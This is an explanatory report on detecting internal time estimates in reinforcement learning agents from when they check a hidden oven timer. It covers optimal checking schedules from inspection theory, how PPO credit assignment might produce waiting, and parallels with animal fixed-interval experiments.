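# Detecting Internal Time Estimates in Reinforcement Learning Agents from How They Wait

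## What is an internal time estimate, and why does success not reveal one?

An internal time estimate is information that an agent carries about how much time has passed and uses to decide when to act. People rely on one when they put soup in the oven, do something else, and come back at about the right moment, or when they begin to suspect that the oven's timer is broken because the food should have been ready a while ago. Researchers look for such estimates in artificial agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. A simulated kitchen is a convenient setting for this. An agent puts an onion in an oven, which starts a hidden timer. After a fixed number of time steps, called the target duration or D, the agent can take out soup and carry it to a counter for a reward. Agents can learn to do this reliably, but even a perfect delivery record is weak evidence that they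 have learned how long the soup takes.

### The rules of the soup task

The kitchen is the work of Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, a set of timing tasks for artificial agents that borrows its setting from the cooking game Overcooked. The task that matters most here is a version of an old procedure from animal psychology, the fixed-interval task. An animal gets nothing for responding before some interval is over, and a reward for responding after it. In the kitchen the rules are these:

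- The agent moves around a small grid that holds an onion dispenser, an oven and a delivery counter. At each time step it picks one of six actions. One of them, "Interact", is how it works the oven.
- Putting the onion in the oven starts the timer. The agent never sees the timer, and nothing in view changes when the soup is ready.
- An attempt to take out the soup is a check. Before D, a check has no effect: it does not spoil the soup, restart the timer or cost any reward. At any step from D on, a check produces the soup. The soup never burns.
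- Delivering the soup pays +1 and ends the episode, which is one run through the task from start to finish. Everything else pays 0. An episode in which the agent has not delivered after 200 steps ends anyway.

Time in this kitchen is counted in discrete steps, and the target duration D is the same in all of an agent's practice episodes. Pednekar and colleagues trained agents on target durations of 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 steps, and gave each agent 900,000 steps of practice.

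### How an agent learns the task

The agent's behaviour follows from its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each of the six actions given the information the agent has. Training improves the policy, and in the soup task the only feedback is the +1 at the end. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *A Practical Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid where the agent earns +1 for reaching the goal square and 0 for every other move. Under this reward, an agent that wanders for a long time before reaching the goal earns the same +1 as one that walks straight there.

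Discounting favours a policy that reaches the reward sooner. A reward that arrives after T steps is multiplied by γ^T, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The sum of the discounted rewards is the return, and training pushes the policy towards a higher return. Pednekar and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so each extra step reduces a reward's value by about one per cent. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same γ in an example where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 to an agent that needs 17.

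Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, trains the agent. During training, a second output of the agent's network (the "critic") estimates the return to expect from each situation. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and less probable if they turned out worse. PPO limits large changes to the policy because they tend to make training unstable. Nobody tells the agent what D is, and no part of this procedure scores the timing of its checks.

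The kitchen is a timing problem because the agent does not see everything that matters, a condition known as partial observability. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which an agent that sees a door could be in any of several places, and the right move may depend on which one. In the kitchen, different moments can look the same. The agent observes only the layout of the grid, its own position, the state of the oven, and whether it is carrying an onion or a soup. If D is 18 and the agent is standing beside the oven, it observes the same thing at the third step of cooking as at the eighteenth, even though a check does nothing at the third step and produces soup at the eighteenth.

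A feedforward network computes its action probabilities from the current observation alone, so it gives the same probabilities at the third and eighteenth steps unless the observation has changed, for example because the agent has moved. A recurrent network also carries a memory state from one step to the next, and that state can differ between the two steps even if the observations match.

Pednekar and colleagues tested both feedforward and recurrent agents. All their agents begin with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which reduces the observation to 64 numbers. The feedforward agent passes these numbers directly to the layers that choose an action, while the recurrent agents first pass them through a memory layer of 8, 125 or 256 units. This layer is either a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design with learned gates that control what the memory keeps, or a continuous-time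 recurrent neural network (CTRNN), which has fewer parameters and is closer to models of biological neurons.

### What having a time estimate involves

To come back to the oven at the right moment and not before, an agent has to track the time since the onion went in and store the target duration. It also has to act on the comparison between them, waiting while the elapsed time is well short of the target and checking the oven once the two are close.

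Tracking elapsed time, knowing how long to wait, and acting on both do not always occur together. A cook with a stopwatch but no recipe can measure how long a dish has been in the oven without knowing when to take it out, while one with a recipe but no clock knows the baking time but has no measure of elapsed time to compare it with. A cook who has both may still open the oven door every ten seconds out of impatience.

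An artificial agent also uses different resources to track elapsed time and to store D. Since D never changes during training, the network's weights can store it along with everything else the agent learns about the kitchen. Elapsed time restarts from zero in each episode and changes at every step, so fixed weights cannot hold it. Tracking it requires a memory state, or some substitute outside the network. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) made a similar distinction in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*: a recurrent agent can store timing information both in its memory and through the learning algorithm, which credits rewards to past states and actions, while a feedforward agent has only the learning algorithm.

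An agent has an internal time estimate, in the sense used here, only if its checking depends on the learned target. The impatient cook checks at every step, so it has no such estimate, even if its network's memory state drifts steadily while the oven is on and an outside observer could read the elapsed time off that state. Constant checking shows that the agent is not using this information to time its checks, but the network may still contain it.

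The definition does not require awareness of time or general skill at timing. An agent could have a usable estimate of 18 steps and still be very bad at estimating 25.

### Two agents with the same score

Two imaginary agents each face an oven with D = 18. The constant checker puts the onion in, stays beside the oven, and tries to take out the soup at every step. About 18 attempts fail before one works. The patient agent puts the onion in, leaves the oven alone for 18 steps, and checks once.

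If fetching the onion and carrying the soup take each agent another 12 steps (an arbitrary number), both deliver at step 30, earn +1, and have a return of 0.99^30, or about 0.74.

It is easy to see why from the formula. Let c be the step of cooking at which the soup leaves the oven, and m the number of steps that go into everything else. Then

return = 0.99^(m + c), where c ≥ D.

Failed checks do not affect the score. The constant checker gets the best possible score because it is never late, and it does so without any of the three abilities. It does not need to know how long the soup has been in or how long soup takes, so it has nothing to compare.

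The patient agent earns no extra reward for having a time estimate. If its estimate is slightly off and it comes back at step 20, its return falls to about 0.725, below that of the agent with no estimate.

The plain success rate is even less informative, because any agent that delivers the soup before the 200-step limit earns +1, including one that tries the oven at random and gets the soup out at step 90.

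The two agents do differ, and a small change to the kitchen would show it. If opening the oven early ruined the soup, the constant checker would never deliver any, while the patient agent would carry on as before. Pednekar and colleagues raise a similar concern about robots that work alongside people, where needless actions can cause problems and repeatedly handling the oven might interfere with the cooking. The agents would also differ if the oven broke and the soup never came. At step 40, the patient agent would have the information it needs to register that something is wrong, but the constant checker would have no way to distinguish step 40 from step 4.

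### Three kinds of timing task

So the soup task is a poor test of timing if we judge agents by whether they succeed. Other tasks test timing better, but there are still reasons to use this one.

Some tasks reward accurate timing. Deverett and colleagues presented an interval to their agents and rewarded them for reproducing it to within a tolerance. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) also trained an agent to time intervals, and compared it with biological systems, in *A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for interval timing*. Chronocooked also includes such tasks. In its exact-timer task, the agent earns the full reward only if it takes the soup out within a set margin before or after D. In its bisection task, the oven runs for either a short or a long duration and then visibly switches to "ready", and the agent has to bring the soup to one counter after a short cook and to a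 different counter after a long one.

In tasks like these, success does carry information about timing. The bisection results even directly measure the gap between completing the task and timing it. The feedforward agents delivered soup to one counter or the other in every run, but met the researchers' criterion for telling short from long in only 8.3 per cent of runs. The LSTM agents with 125 memory units did both in every run, so delivery alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of agent.

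Such a result shows that an agent can learn to time when its reward depends on it. This is worth knowing but unsurprising, because the reward selected for timing. The result does not show whether the agent would have learned anything about duration if timing had not been rewarded.

Other tasks display the time, so an agent can be punctual without having an estimate of its own. If the oven has a countdown, the agent only needs to learn to check the oven when the display reaches zero. A feedforward network is enough for this, since the current observation contains all the information the agent needs. Much practical work on robots that coordinate with people is closer to this case. According to Pednekar and colleagues, those methods typically rely on visible cues from the surroundings or the human partner to determine when to act.

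The fixed-interval soup task rewards only the outcome and hides the time. Pednekar and colleagues describe time as "the only missing piece of information" in their tasks, but an agent can do perfectly well in this one without it. Suppose that agents trained with D = 18 leave the oven alone until about step 17, and that agents trained with D = 6 leave it alone until about step 5. Such agents would have learned something about the duration that the task did not require, because no display showed them the time and checking at every step would have earned at least as much reward. The other two designs cannot show this, because one rewards accuracy, which makes estimating the time part of the task, and the other displays a countdown, so the agent does not need an estimate.

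With this design, the score can't be used as evidence of an internal time estimate. The remaining evidence is the record of the agent's checks, which shows the step at which it starts trying the oven frequently and whether that step changes when D changes.

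## When is constant checking the best policy?

To interpret the step at which an agent starts checking, we first need to know when it should start if only the reward matters. In the soup task, an agent loses nothing by checking from the first step. This is no longer true if each wasted check carries even a tiny penalty. If the soup takes a different time in each episode, the best moments to check depend on how that time varies.

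### Free checks

Let s be the step of cooking at which the agent begins to check at every step without a break. The soup then leaves the oven at s or at D, whichever is later, written max(s, D). Putting this into the earlier formula for the return, with m steps for everything else, gives

return = 0.99^(m + max(s, D)).

The return stays constant as s increases to D, then declines slowly. With D = 18 and m = 12, the return is 0.740 for every s from 0 to 18, so starting early does not reduce it. Starting one step late, at step 19, lowers the return by 1 per cent to 0.732, and starting five steps late, at step 23, lowers it by 4.9 per cent to 0.703.

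The flat part also includes runs of checks with gaps in them. The agent can check or not check at each step from 1 to 17, which gives 2^17 = 131,072 patterns. All of them earn the same return as long as the agent stays by the oven and checks at step 18. They range from constant checking to a single check at step 18.

Pednekar and colleagues call constant checking an optimal policy and note that discounting sets only an implicit upper bound on when the agent should collect the soup.

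The upper bound is a case of a more general rule. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare how fast a reward grows with how fast discounting shrinks it. An agent should wait while the growth rate is higher and collect when the two rates are equal. If a reward grows in proportion to time, the best time to collect it is one divided by the discount rate. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 0.01 per step, so a soup that kept gaining value like this would be worth leaving for about 100 steps. The soup in the kitchen is worth +1 from step D onward, so its growth rate is zero from then on and the agent should take it at once. The rule only covers when to collect the soup and gives no reason to delay checking before D.

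An agent with an imprecise clock has a reason to start checking early. Suppose it aims to start at D, but its actual start is normally distributed around D with a standard deviation of 2 steps. It will be late in half of its episodes, and its average lateness over all episodes will be 0.8 steps, which reduces the return by about 0.8 per cent (own calculation). Aiming four steps earlier shrinks the loss to less than 0.02 per cent, and checking from the beginning removes it. Better timing can therefore, at most, raise this agent's return to that of an agent that has no clock and checks constantly.

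Constant checking also protects against changes in the oven's cooking time. If D dropped from 18 to 12, the constant checker would collect the soup at step 12 without learning anything new, while an agent that still waited until step 18 would lose nearly 6 per cent. Pednekar and colleagues likewise describe immediate checking as robust to any target duration, and add that it lets training converge faster.

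The case for constant checking depends on the agent having nothing better to do. If it could prepare something else during the cooking time, each check would take time away from that work. In the original Overcooked game, an agent also has to fetch a dish for the soup, and it can do this while the soup cooks. The Chronocooked kitchen has only onions and soup, so the agent has nothing else to do once the onion is in the oven.

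### A price on wasted checks

Suppose each failed check lowers the return by c and each step of delay lowers it by k, both measured as fractions of the reward's value. (In the earlier formula for the return, c was the step of collection. From here on, it is the penalty for a failed check.) With a discount factor of 0.99, k is about 0.01.

If c is above zero, an agent with a perfect clock should check once, at D. The line that was flat now slopes up towards D, and constant checking is the worst of the early starts.

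A noisy clock makes the choice harder, because the agent controls only the step it aims for and not the step at which it actually starts. Call the probability of starting late q. The best aim follows from a short calculation, made here and not taken from the literature. Move the aim later by a small amount. In the episodes where the agent would have started early, which have probability 1 − q, it saves c for each step of the move. In the episodes where it starts late, it pays k for each step. At the best aim the two balance:

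c(1 − q) = kq, and so q = c/(c + k).

If a wasted check carries no penalty, c = 0 and the agent should accept no risk of being late. A bell curve always leaves some risk, however early the agent aims, so it should start checking at once. If the penalty for a wasted check equals the penalty for a step of delay, q is one half and the agent should start early as often as late, which puts its median start at D.

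Intermediate penalties lead to intermediate start times. Suppose c = 0.0025 and k = 0.01, so that the penalty for a wasted check is a quarter of the penalty for a step of delay. Then q = 0.2, meaning the agent should accept a 20 per cent chance of starting late. If its start time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 steps, it should aim to start about 1.7 steps before D. With a standard deviation of 4 steps, it should aim for about 3.4 steps before D. The agent with the less precise clock should therefore start earlier, even if both have learned the target duration equally well. So an agent that starts checking before D has not necessarily learned too short a duration.

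The policies in this example differ little in reward. With D = 18, constant checking wastes 18 checks and loses 4.5 per cent of the reward. The agent whose time estimate has a spread of 2 steps loses about 0.7 per cent on average with the best aim, and 1.0 per cent if it aims at D. The estimate therefore saves this agent nearly 4 per cent of the reward, but using the best aim instead of D saves only 0.3 per cent. With D = 4, constant checking loses just 1 per cent, so the same noisy estimate could save very little.

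Operations researchers have long studied this kind of trade-off. In Pollock's *Minimum-Cost Checking Using Imperfect Information*, an observer receives an uncertain measurement at every time step and has to decide whether an event has happened. A false alarm carries a fixed penalty, and a late decision carries a penalty proportional to the delay. These correspond to c and k, although Pollock's observer gets new evidence at each step, while the agent in the kitchen has only the passage of time and its own failed checks to go on.

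A designer can also penalize early action without adding a penalty for each check, as in the Chronocooked tasks that reward accurate timing. In these tasks, the first attempt ends the cooking, so an agent that tries the oven immediately gets underdone soup and a smaller reward.

### Soup that takes a different time in each episode

So far D has been fixed and only the agent's clock has varied. The formula for q also covers an agent with a perfect clock and an unpredictable oven, because the penalty depends only on the gap between the start of checking and the moment the soup is ready. But the formula finds the best time to start constant checking, and if the soup might take anywhere from 5 to 50 steps, the agent would do better to wait a while between checks.

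Engineers call this the inspection problem. A machine fails at an unknown time, and nobody notices until someone inspects it. Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, gives the example of a safety valve. The oven presents the same problem, with "ready" in place of "failed". Munford assumes that an inspection always reveals the true state, does no harm and takes negligible time, and that a failed system stays failed until somebody deals with it. These assumptions fit the oven well. He also notes that there is no inspection problem if the time of failure is known in advance. An agent with a perfect clock and a fixed D is in that situation.

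Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard solution in 1963, in *Optimum Checking Procedures*. Let F(t) be the probability that the soup is ready by time t, and f(t) the density, which measures how likely it is to become ready right around t. The agent plans checks at times T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, and stops when one succeeds. Each check costs c and each unit of delay costs k. (The successful check has a price here too, but since there is always exactly one, this does not affect the best schedule.) Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the solution in its chapter *Inspection Policies* as a recursion, a rule that computes each check from the two before it:

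T_(j+1) − T_j = [F(T_j) − F(T_(j−1))] / f(T_j) − c/k.

To see where this comes from, move the check at T_j slightly later. If the soup became ready between the previous check and this one, the agent now collects it a little later, which costs k times the length of the move. But the moved check also catches any soup that becomes ready just after T_j. Under the old schedule the agent would have found that soup only at T_(j+1). It now saves one check, worth c, and a delay of T_(j+1) − T_j. Setting the expected cost of the move equal to the expected saving gives

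k[F(T_j) − F(T_(j−1))] = f(T_j)[c + k(T_(j+1) − T_j)],

which rearranges to the recursion.

The recursion does not supply the time of the first check, T_1, which has to be found by trial and error. Each guess at T_1 determines the rest of the schedule. If a gap between checks comes out longer than the one before it, the guess was too late, and if a gap comes out negative, the guess was too early. This method works for a class of distributions in which failure becomes more likely with age, and for these the gaps in the best schedule keep getting shorter.

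The chapter works through one such case, in which a typical lifetime is about 450 time units and each check is penalized as much as 10 units of delay. The best times to check are 205.6, 307.6, 392.3 and 467.5, with gaps of 102.0, 84.7 and 75.2 between them. These times fit the recursion. At the first check, F is 0.1556 and f is 0.001389, so the recursion gives a gap of 0.1556/0.001389 − 10 = 102.0 before the second check.

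For the kitchen, it is easier to compare three ovens that all take 18 steps on average. Let a wasted check cost as much as a step of delay (c = k). The best schedules are then as follows (own calculation):

| When the soup becomes ready | Best steps at which to check |
| --- | --- |
| Always at step 18 | 18 |
| Equally likely at any moment from 0 to 36 | 8, 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35, 36 |
| A chance of 1 in 18 at every step, however long it has cooked | 6, 12, 18, 24 and so on |

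In the second oven, the gaps are 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. With a flat distribution, the recursion makes each gap shorter than the last by c/k, which here is one step. An agent has to keep track of where it is in the episode to follow this schedule.

The third oven is the important one for detecting time estimates. Its soup has a constant hazard, meaning that if it is not ready yet, the chance that it becomes ready at the next step is always the same. A failed check therefore puts the agent back exactly where it was when the onion went in, with the same average wait still ahead of it. Whatever gap was best the first time is best every time, so the ideal checks are evenly spaced. In continuous time, with λ for the hazard, the best gap T solves

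e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/k,

and is roughly √(2c/(λk)). With λ = 1/18 and c = k this comes to 6 steps. If a check costs a quarter as much, the gap is 3 steps, and as the cost falls to zero the gap shrinks until the agent is checking constantly.

In this oven, an agent with a perfect clock could use it only to count the few steps since its last check, so its behaviour would look the same at step 60 as at step 6. Munford points out that the exponential is the only continuous distribution with a constant hazard, so an oven that can't be timed at all is a special case. But it is easy to create one by accident, because "ready with probability p at each step" is the simplest way to program a random delay.

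The best gap between checks still depends on how long the soup takes on average. If the average rose from 18 steps to 72, the best gap would double to about 12. Agents from the kitchen with slower soup would therefore check less often than agents from the other kitchen, but they would only have learned a lower rate of checking, which doesn't require timing the soup. To show that an agent tracks elapsed time, a researcher would need to find that its checks become more or less frequent within an episode, in a way that depends on the duration.

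Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* makes the link with the hazard explicit by treating checks as a continuous flow. At a rate of n checks per step, the average delay before the agent finds a ready soup is half a gap, or 1/(2n). Balancing the price of checks against the price of delay gives the best rate at each moment:

n(t) = √(k h(t) / (2c)),

where h(t) is the hazard at time t. So the ideal agent checks more often as the hazard rises and at a steady rate if it stays constant. The approximation breaks down for a fixed D, where the hazard is zero until the soup is suddenly certain to be ready, but that case needs no approximation.

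Checks that become more frequent don't prove that an agent has learned a duration either. Suppose an agent has a clock and knows that the soup will be ready within 36 steps, but has no idea how long it usually takes. If the agent wants to keep its worst possible penalty as low as it can, its best schedule is again 8, 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35, 36 (own calculation). The penalty is the number of checks plus the number of steps between the soup becoming ready and the next check. Within each gap, it is highest when the soup becomes ready just after a check. With this schedule, that maximum is 9 in every gap: one check and 8 steps, two checks and 7 steps, and so on. Munford reports that Derman studied a worst-case problem of this kind in 1961.

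Even when checks have a cost, the total cost often depends only weakly on their timing. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compared the optimal schedule with three simpler approximations for a system with an average life of 200 time units. The optimal first check came at 122.9, while one approximation put it at 113.9 and another at 130.7. All three approximations cost less than half a per cent more than the optimum, so they advised using whichever method is convenient. This is a problem for studying agents, because if the reward is nearly the same for all these schedules, training only weakly favours the best one.

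Engineers still work on the inspection problem. *RASC* (Karanika, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to smart homes, where a central hub has to find out when a blind has closed or an oven has finished. Many devices report their state only when the hub asks, so it must ask often enough to find out promptly, but not so often that it overloads the device or the network. The system chooses when to ask using records of how long each action took in the past. It works with a fixed number of checks instead of a penalty for each check, which gives Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's recursion without the term c/k. In tests driven by recorded action times, it detected completion within 2 to 13 messages, and within 2 to 16 seconds, more than 90 per cent of the time. The hub has a time estimate in the full sense because engineers gave it a clock and a stored distribution of durations.

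### Waiting with the countdown in view

*Let it Cook* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to wait by ranking waiting as a second goal below the task itself, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for each check. The agent first minimizes the time it takes to finish the task. Among equally quick policies, it then chooses the one that requires the fewest decisions. The ranking is strict, so the agent never takes even one extra step to finish, however many decisions that would save.

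One of their test environments is also a soup kitchen based on Overcooked. The agent puts three onions in a pot, which starts an 18-step countdown, and then has to fetch a dish, pick up the soup and deliver it. It loses 1 point per step until it delivers the soup. It can also commit to standing still for 5 or 15 steps, during which it neither observes nor decides anything. For each action in each situation, the learning algorithm keeps updating two estimates, one of future task reward and one of the number of future decisions. It first keeps only the actions whose estimated task reward is within a small tolerance of the best, and then picks the one with the fewest estimated decisions.

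This directly breaks ties like the one in the soup task. When the agent earns the same task reward whether it watches the pot or leaves it alone, the second goal makes leaving it alone the better choice.

The trained agent finished in 33 steps and took the 5-step wait twice. It never took the 15-step wait, although the soup needed 18 steps to cook, because it fetched the dish during that time and had no gap of 15 free steps. This was optimal, since any policy with a 15-step wait would have needed at least 37 steps. When Watson and colleagues instead trained a waiting policy on top of a handwritten policy that stood by the pot, the waiting policy learned to take the 15-step wait.

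In a coffee-making task, a similar combination learned to wait 5 steps while the machine heated up and 15 while it brewed. The researchers then used the longer wait to run a separate routine for fetching sugar, which cut the whole task from 54 steps to 45. A long wait is useful here because it frees the agent for other work, a benefit that the Chronocooked kitchen lacks.

But these agents did not need an internal time estimate. In all of the environments the agent observes the complete state, which in the kitchen includes the number of steps left until the soup is ready. The agent can read how long to wait from that number, and once it has committed to a wait, the environment counts the steps.

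Watson and colleagues expect their method to work well only when the agent can observe everything relevant. They write that if the agent could not tell a soup that had just started cooking from one that was almost ready, it could not learn to wait appropriately. They suggest policies with memory as future work.

Giving the agent memory might not be enough to make the method work with a hidden timer. Ranking speed strictly above all else makes c, the penalty for a wasted check, vanishingly small compared with k, the penalty for a step of delay. By the formula for a noisy clock, the acceptable chance of being late then shrinks towards zero. If c were a millionth of k, an agent with D = 18 and a timing spread of 2 steps should start checking about 9.5 steps before the soup is ready (own calculation). If the ranking were truly strict and timing errors followed a bell curve, the agent should check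 from the start.

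## Why might an agent that can check for free still wait?

An agent trained only to maximize reward, with an imprecise clock, should check from the first step. Yet most of the recurrent agents that Pednekar and colleagues trained in the Chronocooked kitchen waited before checking, and those with larger memories waited longer when the soup took longer. Training may give an agent no reason to check early, even though checking is free. This is a hypothesis developed in this report, not a finding from the literature, and it is based on how policy-gradient training assigns credit.

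### A tie before the soup is ready

PPO makes an action more probable when it turns out better than expected. It measures this by the action's advantage, which is the return the agent can expect after taking the action minus the return it can expect on average from that moment.

Suppose D is 18 and the agent is standing beside the oven at step 3. Checking has no effect at this point, and neither does the "wait" action, so either way the agent is still beside the oven at step 4. Both actions lead to the same future and therefore have the same expected return. This holds even for an agent with memory, because the observation in Chronocooked does not include the agent's last action. The network receives the same input after a failed check as after an idle step, so its memory state is also the same. Training therefore does not systematically favour either action at step 3.

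Checking and waiting are equally valuable until step 18, when checking becomes better. Suppose a new agent beside the oven checks on one step in six and otherwise stays put. A check now produces the soup at once, while after an idle step the next random check is six steps away on average. The check is therefore worth nearly 6 per cent more (own calculation). The difference falls to about 1 per cent once the agent checks on nine steps in ten, but checking is always worth more.

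So the reward determines what the agent should do from D onward, but not how often it should check before D. That depends on the initial policy and on how the network generalizes. An untrained network typically gives its six actions roughly equal probabilities, so the agent starts out checking on about one step in six. The same weights produce the action probabilities at every step, so an update that makes checking more probable at step 18 also makes it more probable at any other step where the network's input and memory state are similar.

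### Telling step 3 from step 18

A feedforward agent beside the oven has the same probability of checking at every step, and each update averages over all the steps it spent there. Checking and idling are equally good for the first 17 steps, but checking is better on the eighteenth. The average update therefore always favours checking slightly, so training should lead to constant checking.

The feedforward agents in Chronocooked did start checking almost at once. *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behavior in an earlier version of the kitchen. With its LSTM layer removed, the agent still delivered soup, but it did so by putting the onion in and trying the oven repeatedly until the soup came out.

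In a recurrent agent, the memory state can differ between steps, so training the agent to check at step 18 may make a check much more likely at step 17 but hardly more likely at step 3. As a toy model, suppose training has raised the probability of a check at step D from one in six to 99 per cent, and the increase in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of checking divided by the probability of not checking) carries over to earlier steps, halving with every h steps from D. The agent then becomes more likely than not to check about 2h steps before D (own calculation). With D = 18, it starts at about step 16 if h is 1, at about step 12 if h is 3, and at the beginning if h is 9 or more.

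More training should gradually make the agent start earlier. With h = 3, raising the probability at D from 99 to 99.9 per cent moves the start from step 12 to step 11.

If this is right, waiting is a by-product of the agent's ability to tell moments apart. The agent does not check at early steps because the reinforcement for checking at D does not extend to those steps, and it gains nothing by waiting. It would still have an internal time estimate in the sense used here, since its checks would depend on elapsed time and the learned D.

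The hypothesis also predicts stray checks. Where training has not changed the initial policy, an agent beside the oven should still check on about one step in six. These checks hardly affect the first-check time, the main measure in Chronocooked, because it is the step at which the final unbroken run of checks begins.

### Noise, exploration and wandering

Real training is noisier than assumed above. Pednekar and colleagues trained their agents on batches of 1,000 steps, or about 33 episodes if each one lasts 30 steps, and went over each batch 20 times. In a sample that small, deliveries will sometimes happen to come sooner after checking at step 5 than after idling, and the update will make checking more likely. The next batch may make it less likely. Nothing corrects these shifts, so over 900 batches they can add up until the agent nearly always checks at step 5, or never does. Agents that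 start from different random weights should therefore differ a lot in how often they check early in the interval, and much less at D.

PPO also spreads credit backwards from D. When the soup comes out, the expected return jumps, and earlier actions get part of the credit. With common settings, an action three steps earlier gets 83 per cent as much credit as the successful check, and an action ten steps earlier gets 54 per cent (own calculation).

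An idle step at the same moment would get the same share, so this does not favour checking over idling. But close to D, walking away delays the soup, which gives checking and idling an equal advantage over moving. The basic policy gradient strengthens each action in proportion to its current probability, so whichever of the two is more common gains probability faster. If generalization has already made checks common just before D, they will become more common still, and the final run of checks will get longer.

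Researchers also often encourage exploration by adding an entropy bonus, a training term that favours policies that spread their probability over several actions. If two actions have the same advantage, the bonus pushes them towards equal probability. If the agent can tell the steps apart, the bonus therefore pushes it away from constant checking before D.

In the 2025 study, Pednekar and colleagues set the strength of this bonus to 0.05 and found that the bonus made the agent move around the grid while the soup cooked. In Chronocooked they set it to 0, and the recurrent agents with larger memories still waited, so the bonus is not necessary for waiting. How much it contributes to waiting is unclear, because the two studies differ in other ways. The 2025 agents trained for only 100,000 steps, and they could deliver several soups in each 100-step episode.

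Movement complicates the record in any case. An agent can only check when it is next to the oven, so one that wanders off makes no checks and may seem to be waiting. This can happen without any bonus. At step 3 of 18 there is time to walk away and come back, so moving is tied with checking and idling, and training has little reason to remove it. It would help to report checks as a share of the steps that the agent spends beside the oven. (An agent could also use its movements as a clock, which is a separate problem.)

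The main experiment of the 2025 study may show what happens when early steps do earn reward. One group of agents only cooked. Another also played a number game, in which a second counter displayed numbers for four steps after the onion went in. The agent earned +1 for each correct response, which was "interact" for numbers below 5 and "wait" for the rest. At all four target durations, from 7 to 10 steps, the agents with the number game made their first check later on average, even though they had time to return to the oven before the soup was ready. Pednekar and colleagues compare this to people, who produce longer intervals when a second task occupies them.

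A simpler possibility, based on the learning argument, is that some of the agent's tendency to wait may have carried over from the game to the steps that followed. "Wait" was the right response to six of the ten numbers, so the game directly reinforced waiting just before the agent needed to check the oven.

### Training runs that would test the hypothesis

The most direct test is to change the initial policy. Researchers could first train an agent on soup that is ready after one step, so that it learns to check immediately, and then switch to D = 18. If early checks are no better or worse than idling, the agent should keep checking constantly. If it learns to wait, something in training favours waiting.

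Researchers could give a feedforward agent a display of the elapsed steps, using either a separate light for each step or a single dial. The information and the reward would be the same in both versions, but neighbouring steps would look much more alike on the dial. If generalization determines when checking starts, the agent with the dial should start earlier.

Some evidence may already be available. Pednekar and colleagues saved a copy of each Chronocooked network every 50,000 steps, or 18 copies over a full fixed-interval run. If the hypothesis is right, the first-check time should fall slowly towards zero in the later copies while the score stays the same. A move towards D would be evidence against the hypothesis.

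Other useful variations would be to change only the entropy bonus, or to disable movement while the oven is on. Researchers could also give the agent a tiny reward, such as 0.0001, for each failed check. That would break the tie in favour of checking, so with enough training, any waiting that depends on the tie should disappear.

### Animals on the same schedule

Animals on fixed-interval schedules also pause, even though they lose no food by responding early. The procedure goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner in the 1930s. According to the foreword to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's 2015 electronic edition of *Schedules of Reinforcement*, his 1957 book with Charles Ferster, Skinner was running out of homemade food pellets one Saturday afternoon and asked himself why he had to reward every press of the bar. This led him to the first one-minute schedule.

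Lejeune, Richelle and Wearden (2006), in *About Skinner and time*, write that after a few tens of sessions, the animal typically responds little or not at all early in the interval, then faster and faster as it goes on.

Schneider (1969), in *A two-state analysis of fixed-interval responding in the pigeon*, trained pigeons on six intervals from 16 to 512 seconds. After each reward, a pigeon responded at a low, constant rate, then switched abruptly to a high, roughly constant one. The time of the switch varied, but on average it came about two-thirds of the way through the interval, or about 11 seconds into the shortest and nearly six minutes into the longest. Averaging over many such intervals would produce a smooth rise in response rate even if every switch was abrupt. But Lejeune and colleagues write that the rise is also visible within individual intervals, so averaging may not explain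 all of it.

The toy model also gives a start at two-thirds of D if h is about a sixth of D. This is weak support, since h can be set to fit almost any start. To match all six of Schneider's intervals, h would have to grow in proportion to the interval, which would mean that two moments a given number of seconds apart are harder to distinguish in a long interval than in a short one.

An experiment by Ferster and Skinner better supports the idea that telling moments apart matters. They projected a slit onto the key that the pigeons pecked and changed the slit's size as time passed. Lejeune and colleagues report that the pigeons soon confined their pecking to the period just before the food, so they made fewer early responses when they had a clearer signal of elapsed time. The generalization argument predicts this, but so does any theory in which animals wait as precisely as they can.

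A mere tie is harder to reconcile with how animals learn the schedule. *Effects of neonatal inhalation exposure to ultrafine carbon particles*, a toxicology study that taught mice to press a lever for food and then put them on a 60-second schedule, describes the usual course of learning, in which responding is uniform at first and pauses after each reward develop over the sessions. These animals are in much the same position as the agent that first learns to check immediately and then gets slower soup. They lose their early responses, whereas a tie would have left those responses in place.

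Skinner's rats also cut back on responses that made no difference. In one experiment he stopped requiring a press and delivered food every six minutes. Over nine days the rats pressed much less, though they did not stop, and their pressing recovered quickly when he restored the requirement.

### Effort, clocks and competing behaviour

Effort could explain why animals drop useless responses. Pressing a lever takes energy, so the penalty c for a wasted check is above zero, and even a very small c could be enough to have this effect. Suppose an animal's start times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the interval (an arbitrary figure). By the earlier formula, q = c/(c + k), starting, on average, two-thirds of the way through the interval is optimal if the penalty for a second of responding is 1.3 per cent of the penalty for a second of delay (own calculation).

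But effort only gives the animal a reason to respond less. To respond less early and more later, it also needs some way to tell early from late. Lejeune and colleagues report that in 1970 Peter Dews ruled out one simple candidate, that responding at one moment cues responding at the next. He interrupted the pattern by changing the stimuli, and responding still rose.

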